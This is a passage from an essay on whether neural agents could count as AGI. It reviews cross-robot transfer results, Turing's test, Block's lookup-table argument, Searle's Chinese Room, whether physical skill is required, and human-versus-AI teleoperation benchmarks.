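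Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions, allowed a broader test. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a network trained on this mixture beat the original methods in four of five settings where data was scarce. Where one robot had plenty of data, the mixture gave no advantage over training on that robot's data alone.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested transfer more directly with a pair of tabletop arms called ALOHA, a second two-armed robot and a humanoid. Each robot had to do tasks for which DeepMind had data only from another robot. Networks trained on data from a single robot did poorly. A network trained on data from all three, with a method meant to align their movements, did much better and completed some of the tasks. The humanoid had the least data and gained most from the other robots' data, but the alignment method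 helped it less, perhaps because its body was so different.

In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues described a network from the startup Physical Intelligence in *π0.7*. The network used a robot to fold a T-shirt, though its training data had no examples of that robot folding laundry. It did about as well as expert human operators did when they first tried the task by controlling the robot remotely. It also matched specialists on several difficult tasks without fine-tuning.

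Gato's designers turned all its training data into tokens, and they also discarded poor episodes. This avoided much of a problem identified by Ai and colleagues, who found that a network trained naively on recordings of mixed quality averages different ways of doing a task and performs badly. Ai and colleagues kept poor recordings in their own data, but labeled each recording with its speed, quality and any mistakes. The network could then learn from the failures, and they could still ask it for fast, high-quality work.

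They also had the network load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Live in the Future reports that the network's training data contained only two episodes with an air fryer. In one, a robot pushed the air fryer closed, and in the other, a different robot put a plastic bottle inside. The network combined what it learned from these episodes with other skills, which Gato never showed any sign of doing. But a person could coach the network step by step through a new task like this, and engineers then used the coaching to train it to do the task alone.

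Learning several things together now sometimes works better than learning them separately. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) trained one network on several tasks and robots, and the network succeeded 91.67% of the time, compared with 86.67% for networks fine-tuned on one task each. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a single controller for 12 humanoid robots earned about 85% as much reward as controllers specialized for each robot. After further training on each robot, it earned about 10% more than they did, so the shared training was a better starting point than no training.

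Transfer between robots still depends heavily on how similar they are. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that current methods struggle when a new robot differs greatly from those in the training data. *Cloak* (2026) notes that most networks need new data or an extra trained component for each new robot. One much-cited exception works with different arms, but always with the same kind of gripper. Researchers also lack a good theory of which data from other robots will help, according to *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026).

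### Transfer between games and computer programs

Gato's clearest failure was in games, where results have also improved since. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a network to imitate 40,000 hours of gameplay from more than 1,000 games. On games outside its training, the network succeeded up to 52% more often than networks trained from scratch, whereas Gato's earlier training made it worse at boxing. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports scores near or above human players' on most of a set of unfamiliar web games, but it counts the best of five attempts at each game, which inflates its scores.

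Training on one task can still interfere with performance on another. *Gym-V* (2026) trained networks on one kind of visual puzzle or game and tested them on others. Broad training tended to carry over, but narrow training could teach habits that were wrong elsewhere. Practice at FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling in, made a network worse at the number puzzle 2048. Even when transfer succeeds, it is often limited. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a network that learned to imitate simple expert programs on two or three browser games, then completed the first task in two new games in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts. The best alternatives managed 19 and 12.

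*SEAgent* (2025) trained agents to operate computer programs. Training one agent on all the programs at once worked worse than training a specialist for each. The researchers then had a single network imitate the specialists' successful attempts, as DeepMind had done with Gato, and let it keep practicing by itself. It outperformed the specialists combined. The disk-drive comparison doesn't fit this agent, because a drive full of specialists would have performed worse.

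Networks also need less help with new tasks and robots than they used to. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that one of Google DeepMind's networks can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. Parada still calls moving skills from one body to another "incredibly difficult". Collecting 200 examples for one robot is realistic, but someone has to collect new examples for each unfamiliar robot.

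## Whether the right behaviour would be enough

Gato and its successors make plenty of mistakes, but suppose engineers built a robot that moved and spoke as well as a capable person in every situation a person could meet. It would fit the plain definition of AGI, because it could do any task a human can. Some philosophers would still deny that it was intelligent, because they think intelligence depends on what happens between the input and the output.

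### Turing's substitute question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether machines can think, but declined to define "machine" or "think". He wrote that if ordinary usage determined what the words meant, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a man and a woman in another room give written answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

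An experiment could answer this question. Written answers also separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw no point in penalizing a machine for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. He accepted that a machine might fail the game because it thought in a way very unlike ours, so failing would prove little, but he thought this needn't trouble anyone if a machine passed. Stevan Harnad later proposed a robotic version that tests physical abilities as well as intellectual ones.

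The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that this standard, taken strictly, would prevent anyone from knowing that other people think. In practice, examiners question students aloud to find out whether they understand a poem or have learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine that could explain why "a winter's day" could not replace "a summer's day", and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss this as an easy trick. He thought Jefferson had in mind tricks like switching on a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

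Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that judges in a 2025 study took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. Morris and colleagues think such results often show how easy it is to fool people.

Morris and colleagues nevertheless keep Turing's basic idea by defining AGI by capabilities and not processes. A machine's abilities are easier to measure than whether it thinks, and they matter more for its effects on the world. On their view, an AGI need not be conscious or understand anything the way people do. Scientists have no agreed method of detecting consciousness in machines, so a definition that required it would be hard to apply. Morris and colleagues allow that better tools for examining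 the insides of neural networks could make processes measurable, and that future definitions might include them.

### A machine that only looks up answers

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no pattern of behavior is enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He attacked the most careful behavioral definition he could construct, which says that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. It refers to a capacity so that people who are paralyzed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. His argument has five premises:

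1. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour, so there are only finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. A large team with enough time could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies make sense. Block suggests that the team write down what his Aunt Bertha might say, to give the replies a consistent personality.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth.
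4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is search a list.

Therefore, the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its behavior matters too.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly in both games without any skill at chess. Similarly, if the machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Critics of Gato made the related complaint that its abilities belonged to the experts it copied. But Block adds that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, without programmers, because its processing is so simple.

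Block accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He claims only that at least one way of producing behavior, looking everything up, is too simple to count as intelligence. His machine is essentially Turing's recorded sonnet with enough extra recordings and switches to pass the oral exam.

Block also extends the argument to senses and movements. He argues that if sensors round off their readings finely enough, the rounding makes no difference to behavior. Only finitely many sequences of sensory input are then possible in a limited time, and programmers could list the right movement for each. Such a robot could have "every behavioral capacity possessed by humans". It would follow a policy in the formal sense described earlier, with the next action written down for every possible history.

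### How big the table would be

Suppose a crude robot can distinguish only 1,000 observations and receives ten a second. In one minute it receives 600, so there are 1,000^600, or 10^1,800, possible histories. The table needs an action for each of these and for each shorter history, though the shorter ones add only about 0.1%.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson cites an upper limit of roughly 10^122 bits on the information in any observable process. At one bit per entry, a table of that size would cover 40 observations, or four seconds of the robot's operation. The number of entries in a table covering 80 years would have about 76 billion digits.

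Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, did a similar calculation for speech. He assumed a memory as big as the universe, with one bit in each Planck volume, a region far smaller than any atom. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he estimated that each word carries about five bits of information, or 16.7 bits a second. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the memory could cover only 37 seconds of conversation. A universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. If the memory also has to be close enough for signals to arrive in time, the limit falls to 27 seconds. A more realistic memory, with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimeter, would last less than six seconds.

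### Whether its size answers Block

Block knew that the table was too big to build, and mentioned an estimate of 10^1,500 conversations for an hour-long test. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition should be right about imaginary cases as well as real ones. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but admitted that they would only postpone the point at which it became too big.

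His reply succeeds against anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for behavior, but it is a much weaker objection to treating behavior as evidence of intelligence. Nobody can build a machine that passes a long, unpredictable test by looking up whole histories, so a real machine that passes must work some other way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed changing the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in its search. Block answers that this concedes his own point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the system. Block is right, but the concession is small, since a limit on size or computing time barely constrains how the system works. Block also worries that human brains may use methods that would eventually lead to such an explosion, so a strict ban would classify people as unintelligent.

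With a graded measure, nobody has to decide exactly how much storage is too much. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines an "intelligence density", which is log₂(*m*) / (*mb*) for a lookup table with *m* entries of *b* bits each. A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits scores 10 / 10,240, or about 0.001, and the score approaches zero as the table grows. A system that handles the same inputs with far less storage scores higher.

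Some critics describe language models as approximations of Block's machine. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that research into how these networks compute their answers makes that description increasingly hard to defend. Storage limits also count against it. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights could store the crude robot's complete table for only four observations, or 0.4 seconds, so it can't be handling long conversations by pure lookup. It could still be relying on a large collection of shallow rules of thumb.

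### Whether a table could learn

A robot controlled by a lookup table could behave as if it were learning, even though the table never changes, because the entry it uses depends on its whole history, including any lessons. If someone spent a year teaching it Finnish, it would reach entries in which it speaks Finnish, which it wouldn't reach without the lessons. If its programmers had filled in the table that way, the robot would appear from the outside to learn as fast as a person.

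Block concedes that his machine might lack information about events after its programmers finished, and says that an intelligent castaway would too. But a table that covered every possible input would have entries for every possible news report, including the true ones, so the machine could discuss the news after receiving it.

The table could therefore satisfy Shanahan's learning-based definition. It could also get a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are scored only on a player's actions. But it would score about zero under Chollet's formula, like any system with all its skills built in. That result seems right for the table, though it seemed strange for a system that could do 1,000 jobs.

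The table works only for conversations up to the length its programmers planned for. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years.

### The Chinese Room and the robot

Block's argument applies to one very simple kind of machine. Searle (1980) made the much broader claim in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program, however sophisticated, is never by itself enough for understanding.

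Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are passing in stories and questions. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

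One response, which Searle calls the robot reply, closely resembles the sensorimotor argument. It puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the program perceives and acts instead of only exchanging symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that symbols could then get their meaning from causal connections to the things they stand for. For example, the symbol for "hamburger" might appear whenever the camera points at a hamburger.

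Searle answers that the robot reply concedes that a program alone isn't enough, because it adds a connection to the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes, so he concludes that the camera and motors add no understanding.

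Gato's interface fits this description well. If Searle worked through Gato's arithmetic by hand, he might receive an elbow angle as token 32,779 and send a motor command as token 32,768. He could not tell from either number that he was controlling an arm.

The best-known objection is the systems reply, which says that Searle is only one part of the room and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorize the rules and apply them in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that the memorized program is a second system that understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle considers this absurd, and says that the only reason to believe it is that the system passes the Turing test, when the dispute is about whether that test is adequate. That is a fair complaint, but Searle also assumes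 something in dispute, that he would know about any understanding inside him.

Memorizing the rules also works less well against the robot reply. Even if Searle memorizes the rule book, the robot's camera and legs remain outside his head and connect the robot to the world, so his ignorance is weak evidence about what the whole robot understands.

In another reply, the program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who runs the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thinks understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, which a simulation of its firing patterns lacks. He allows that other materials might have those powers and leaves the question to experiment.

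William Lycan raised a problem for this kind of thought experiment when responding to a similar one by Block. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's brain, you would see molecules bouncing around, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with the person's experience. Block accepts that this weakens the intuition behind his example, though he thinks a different version avoids the problem. Lycan's point also applies to the Chinese Room, because you can't reliably judge what the whole can understand by looking at one working part.

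Other critics say that Searle encourages readers to imagine a program as crude as a lookup table. They argue that a program compact enough to run on a real computer would need to represent concepts, learn and reason, which is much of what people expect a mind to do. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but doesn't endorse it. The reply would mean that one of two systems with identical behavior had a mind because it used fewer resources.

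The dispute also depends on what "understanding" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle's later work closely links understanding to consciousness, and that people who reject this link could hold that a program understands without being conscious.

Searle never says the room answers badly or the robot moves badly. He even agrees that if a robot behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as nobody knew how it worked.

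### Whether approximating intelligence is enough

In 2023, some researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in a language model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The same disagreement returned in 2026, after Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* essay that current language models are already AGI.

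Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay confuses increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behavior. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly or flexibly outside that task.

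They also describe a 2025 study in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for cases like this, where plausible text replaces real evaluation.

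Both examples involve differences in behaviour, which the imaginary machines of Block and Searle don't have. A test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have distinguished the models from the people, and a pigeon's behaviour is enough to show that it can't do most human tasks. The examples are good reasons to test systems more widely, but they don't show that a system that passed all the wider tests would lack general intelligence.

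Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger argument if they mean that knowing a system's processes helps to predict behavior nobody has tested. Suppose one calculator stores the sum of every pair of numbers up to 100, and another adds digit by digit and carries. Both pass every test with numbers up to 100, but anyone who looks inside can see that the first will fail at 101 plus 5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that human-like behavior in language models is often brittle, so that small changes to a problem can cause errors, and recommends studying the networks' internal workings alongside their behavior. Even someone who defines AGI purely by tasks has a reason to study those workings, because nobody can test every task.

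Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues argue we should judge machines' general intelligence as we judge other people's, from increasingly demanding evidence of what they can do. They regard the human brain as only one possible design for an intelligent system.

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit that an unexpected performer did well but call the performance mere imitation. His examples include the eighteenth-century reception of the Black poet Phillis Wheatley and modern debates about animals and language models. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of the charge of imitation, but the charge is sometimes true, as it was of Jones, who was copying the grandmasters' moves. Critics can avoid the trap by saying what a mere imitator would get wrong and then testing for it. For example, they could test Jones by giving him a single opponent.

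### Definitions about minds and definitions about tasks

Block and Searle both assume their machines behave perfectly, so their arguments can't show that either machine fails a task. Whether the machines would count as AGI depends on whether the definition requires anything besides the ability to do tasks.

| What the definition requires | Block's table, if it could exist | Searle's robot, with a good enough program |
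|---|---|---|
| Doing any task a human can | Qualifies, up to its time limit | Qualifies |
| Learning any human task, judged by results | Qualifies, up to its time limit | Qualifies |
| Acquiring skills efficiently, by Chollet's formula | Fails | Depends on how much the program already contained |
| Having a mind that understands | Fails, according to Block | Fails, according to Searle |

The plain definition is about tasks, as are those of Nilsson, OpenAI, and Morris and colleagues. Legg and Hutter's formula also scores only what an agent achieves. The people who chose the term "artificial general intelligence" had rejected "strong AI" partly because it already implied a mind, which is a reason not to read that implication into the word "intelligence" in the new term.

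The sensorimotor argument therefore survives both objections if its conclusion is only that a neural agent could do any human task. Its weak point is still premise 3. Block's table doesn't support that premise, because he supposes that programmers have filled in the right actions.

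## Whether a body and physical skill are required

A neural agent that could do any human task would have to cook, lay bricks and cut hair as well as write and calculate. People disagree about whether an AGI must do such things, partly because "AGI needs a body" can mean three different things:

- An AGI must be able to do physical tasks.
- An AGI must have learned through a body, by sensing and acting in the world.
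- An AGI must be able to control a body if someone gives it one.

A language model on a server with no robot attached can't make coffee. It might still be able to control a robot if somebody connected one, just as a tennis player without a racquet still has the skill to serve. A robot could also do every physical task using a network trained only on text and recordings of people at work, even though the network never learned anything through a body of its own.

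| Definition of AGI | Must it do physical tasks? | Must it be able to control a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Any task a human can do | Yes | Yes |
| Shanahan: can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human | It must be able to learn them, on the natural reading | Yes, after learning |
| Legg and Goertzel: cognitive tasks people can typically do | No | No |
| Whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection | Only by remote control | Yes |
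| Morris and colleagues: a share of cognitive tasks, at a given level | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten cognitive domains | No | Only a mouse pointer |

None of these definitions implies that an AGI must have learned through a body, because none of them mentions where its abilities came from. The claim that an AGI must learn through a body is about how to build one, and experiments could settle it.

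Even a definition limited to tasks done on a computer includes some physical work, because people already operate robots from computers, often to record demonstrations for training. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, Loki Robotics has cleaning robots in offices and on campuses and relies on human operators for many unusual situations. An AI that could do everything a remote worker can would therefore have to be able to clean an office by operating a robot.

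### The case for leaving physical tasks out

Morris and colleagues write that physical skill makes a system more general, but that a system can be an AGI without it. They observe that most definitions concern non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. Neither observation is much of an argument for leaving physical skill out of the definition, and the lag is only a reason to expect AGI later.

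Hendrycks and colleagues have a better reason. They want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Attaching a stronger motor to a network doesn't make it more intelligent. But they also exclude motor skills, which depend on much more than the actuators. A surgeon's hands are much like anyone else's, and most of what she gained from ten years of training is in her brain. Their own tests even include a little motor control, since the speed domain covers how quickly and accurately a system can move a mouse pointer.

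A physicist who loses the use of her arms and legs can no longer make coffee, but nobody would say she has lost her general intelligence. General intelligence therefore can't require the ability to do physical tasks.

The intelligence of people paralyzed by injury doesn't show that the ability to control a body is irrelevant, because the injury may have left this ability partly intact. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a woman who had been paralyzed for nearly 15 years had steered a robot arm with signals from her brain and used it to drink coffee from a bottle. Someone paralyzed from birth is a harder case, because they may never have moved a limb and can still be as intelligent as anyone. This also counts against the claim that general intelligence has to come from moving around and handling things.

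The argument from paralysis has less force against the plain definition, which requires a system to do any task a human can. Many humans can carry a sofa upstairs, so the system must be able to do that too. Anyone who wants to exclude physical tasks has to add the word "cognitive", as Legg and Goertzel did.

### The case for including them

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak devised the coffee test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later proposed a harder version, in which a machine has to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. According to Morris and colleagues, this was one of five tasks Marcus suggested for judging AGI. The other four, none of which needs a body, were understanding a movie, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Marcus has since co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and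 colleagues, which doesn't include cooking, so he was at least willing to accept a definition without it.

Kitchens are a popular test because they combine physical skill with common sense. A language model could probably guess from photographs which cupboard to open and which button to press to make coffee. It would still need to control its grip on a thin paper filter and stop pouring before the cup overflowed.

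The psychologist Stevan Harnad wanted to test physical abilities for a different reason. In his Total Turing Test, a candidate has to be indistinguishable from a person in what it does with objects as well as in what it says. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compared a machine that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the ability to pick out things with the senses.

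Harnad argues that only some words need to be connected directly to sensory experience. In his example, a person who has learned from experience to recognize horses and stripes can recognize a zebra after hearing that it is a striped horse. A person can also learn to recognize horses by sight, without touching them. Harnad's argument therefore supports giving an AGI cameras more than it supports requiring physical skills such as saddling a horse. Many networks now train on images as well as text.

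Benjamin Spiegel argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that a complete definition of AGI must include problems that arise in the physical world, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. People can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Spiegel suspects that language models rely on a huge collection of rules of thumb about symbols. For example, one network trained on lists of Othello moves had learned to treat square B4 as empty if B4 did not appear before A4 in the list, which is wrong in some games.

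Spiegel concludes that manipulating symbols cannot solve many physical problems. Taken literally, this would mean that no computer-controlled robot could solve them, but Gato stacked blocks by producing tokens, which are symbols. The argument is more convincing as a claim that written descriptions lack information that physical tasks require. A robot cannot learn how hard to press on a broom from a written description of the floor, so a network trained only on descriptions has to get that information somewhere else.

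Spiegel also writes that universal function approximators have already solved the most challenging mathematical part of AGI, and that people still have to list the functions an AGI needs and arrange them into a whole. This account omits training, which is the hardest step in the sensorimotor argument.

Tan and Jaiswal argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that no test of AGI is both objective and widely accepted, so people have to judge for themselves whether a system qualifies. They consider a body the key to a convincing demonstration.

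An experiment with Anthropic's Claude models supports them to some extent. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot that the models controlled. The models nearly always responded well to the descriptions, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood what was around them. One small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the models failed because they misunderstood the scene, not because the robot lost its grip, and the written test had not revealed this problem.

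### Learning through a body

Some researchers think AGI will have to learn by acting. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl propose systems that perceive, act, remember and learn in an environment as the next step toward AGI, in contrast to models that learn from a fixed dataset. Morris and colleagues don't mention a body in their definition of AGI, but they allow that some cognitive tasks might require knowledge of the world that a system can get only through one. In that case, some routes to AGI would require a body.

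Recent results suggest that records of bodily movement are very useful for training, but can come from someone else's body. LiberAI (2026), a robotics company, trained networks on recordings from gloves that measure people's hand movements. After the same further training on robots, a network first trained on 10,000 hours of glove recordings handled objects better than one first trained on two million hours of ordinary web video. Unlike the videos, the glove recordings included direct measurements of the movements.

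GPT-6 Astra is evidence that a model can learn a surprising amount of physical skill without specializing in robots. In the fall of 2026 it briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of networks built for robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra directly set the gripper's exact positions, whereas earlier language models had mostly given general instructions to a separate robot network. Astra also used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and did it very well by the fifth attempt. But it needed several seconds of processing between movements, which is too slow for most physical work.

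### Moravec's paradox

Melanie Mitchell's explanation is that definitions dropped physical work because it was too hard for robots. This relies on a pattern that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move.

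Moravec, and later Goldfeder and colleagues, explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain has evolved large, efficient machinery for both that works without conscious effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. We find it hard because we are bad at it, so a machine doesn't need to be very good to match us.

The two kinds of problem also differ for a computer. One line of text can describe a chess position completely, and a program can look for a checkmate in one move by trying a few dozen moves. A sock on a chair can't be described this way, because it can lie in endlessly many shapes, its far side is hidden, and it changes shape as soon as a robot touches it.

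A more recent explanation is that engineers have far more data about reasoning than about movement. The internet contains an enormous amount of text but very few records of the forces and joint angles involved in folding a shirt. The glove experiment fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, some of the difficulty will disappear as companies record more movement. The two explanations are compatible, since people hardly ever write down what they do without thinking.

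The paradox still describes GPT-6 Astra fairly well. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra excelled at the RoboDojo tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and struggled with those that required precision. The best specialized robot networks had the opposite strengths. Astra's lead therefore depended on how many tasks of each kind RoboDojo's designers included.

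Moving around is no longer as hard for machines as Moravec's comparison suggests. Rivière and Denain describe navigation as the most mature ability of today's robots, and robots already deliver food in several cities. Handling objects is still much harder than moving around, because a delivery robot can usually tolerate small errors of position and doesn't have to control its force against an object.

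Moravec's paradox weakens the case for a purely cognitive definition. If seeing and moving take up much of the brain's machinery, a definition that excludes them leaves out a large part of what the brain does. It seems better to include physical tasks without failing a system merely because nobody has built it a good enough body.

### A test that separates mind from hardware

One way to compare a person and an AI on physical tasks is to have them operate the same robot. Suppose the robot has two arms and stands in a kitchen that neither operator has seen. The person sits in another room and sees only what the robot's cameras show. Both operators send commands through the same software and get ten hours to practice on other tasks. They then attempt the same 50 undisclosed tasks within the same time limits. The judges don't know which operator is controlling the robot.

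| Result on a task | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | The AI has this skill at the operator's level, at least with this robot. |
| Only the person succeeds | The robot is good enough, so the AI lacks some perception, planning, control or speed. |
| Only the AI succeeds | The AI is better than this operator with these controls. |
| Both fail | The robot, the controls or the practice time may be inadequate. The result says little about the AI. |

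If the person succeeds at 40 of the 50 tasks and the AI at 30 of those 40, the AI's fair score is 75%. The 10 tasks the person failed are excluded because they may be impossible with that robot. They still matter under the plain definition. For example, if the robot has no sense of touch, neither operator can use its fingers to find a patient's pulse, and the judges would need a better robot to learn whether the AI could.

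Karol Hausman, who works on robot networks at Physical Intelligence, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that more than a decade ago robots could already clean an entire house if a person controlled them remotely. Hausman concludes that intelligence, not hardware, has always been the bottleneck in robotics.

Identical controls can favor either the person or the AI. A person may do best with a joystick and live video, and a language model with typed commands and still pictures. The controls can also hold back a capable AI. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, Astra had to wait for a new AI response after each command, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With software that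 let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell to 4 minutes. The model and the arms were the same, so a poor result with the original software would have reflected the software as much as Astra. Each side should probably be able to choose from the same set of controls.

Giving a person and an AI equal practice on a robot doesn't make them equally experienced, because the person has spent a lifetime using hands. This matters if the test is meant to compare how fast they learn. If the test only measures whether the AI can do the task, the person's experience is part of the standard the AI has to meet.

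### People and AI on the same robot

Several experiments come close to this test. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map but no arms. Language models and three people controlled it with the same commands, such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, taking a photograph and sending a message. The people controlled it through a web page and didn't know the building or the tasks in advance.

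The overall job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Sharrock and colleagues tested parts of it separately, such as working out which package probably contained the butter, detecting that the recipient had moved, and waiting until the recipient had picked the butter up. People completed 95% of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. No model ever detected that the recipient was missing, while the people always did. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth in front of the packages until it lost track of where it was.

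Since the robot had no hands, poor grip can't explain these failures. The controls can't easily explain them either, because Sharrock and colleagues designed them to suit language models. A version of Gemini with extra training for robots did worse than the ordinary one. The models are more than a year old, though, and newer ones such as Astra may do considerably better.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested physical skill instead of judgment. The task was to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with a single robot arm. People controlled the arm remotely in 396 runs. Four AI networks, trained on about 13 hours of demonstrations, then controlled the same arm. Arkhangelskiy measured the average time per item over a four-minute window, counting any item the robot permanently lost as taking the full four minutes.

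| Who controlled the arm | Average time per item |
|---|---|
| People | 10.5 seconds |
| NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 seconds |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | 77.7 seconds |
| Action Chunking Transformer | 100.9 seconds |
| Hugging Face's SmolVLA | 165.8 seconds |

The best networks took about seven times as long as people using the same arm. Arkhangelskiy also gives a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably for people using their own hands. If so, people are about four times slower with the robot than by hand, and the networks are about seven times slower than people using the robot. In that case, the networks account for most of the gap, as Hausman would expect, but the hardware and controls account for a substantial part.

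These figures may be somewhat unfair to the networks. Arkhangelskiy trained each one with its standard settings without trying to optimize it, and any operator who could see the arm directly would have had an advantage over the networks, which relied on cameras. The networks were also easily disturbed. Moving the camera and bins to the other side of the robot changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points, while the same move would probably affect a person much less.

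*Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) reports that a robot controlled by a neural network reached near-human speed on three tasks, including folding a shirt and fitting circuit boards into a holder with a margin of about 0.2 millimeters. The people in this comparison imitated a robot's style of movement and worked at a comfortable pace, so they could have gone faster. The times also don't measure how often the network fails. Another network, π0.7, matched expert operators' first try at folding a T-shirt, but the operators would have improved with practice.

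### Robots in unfamiliar homes

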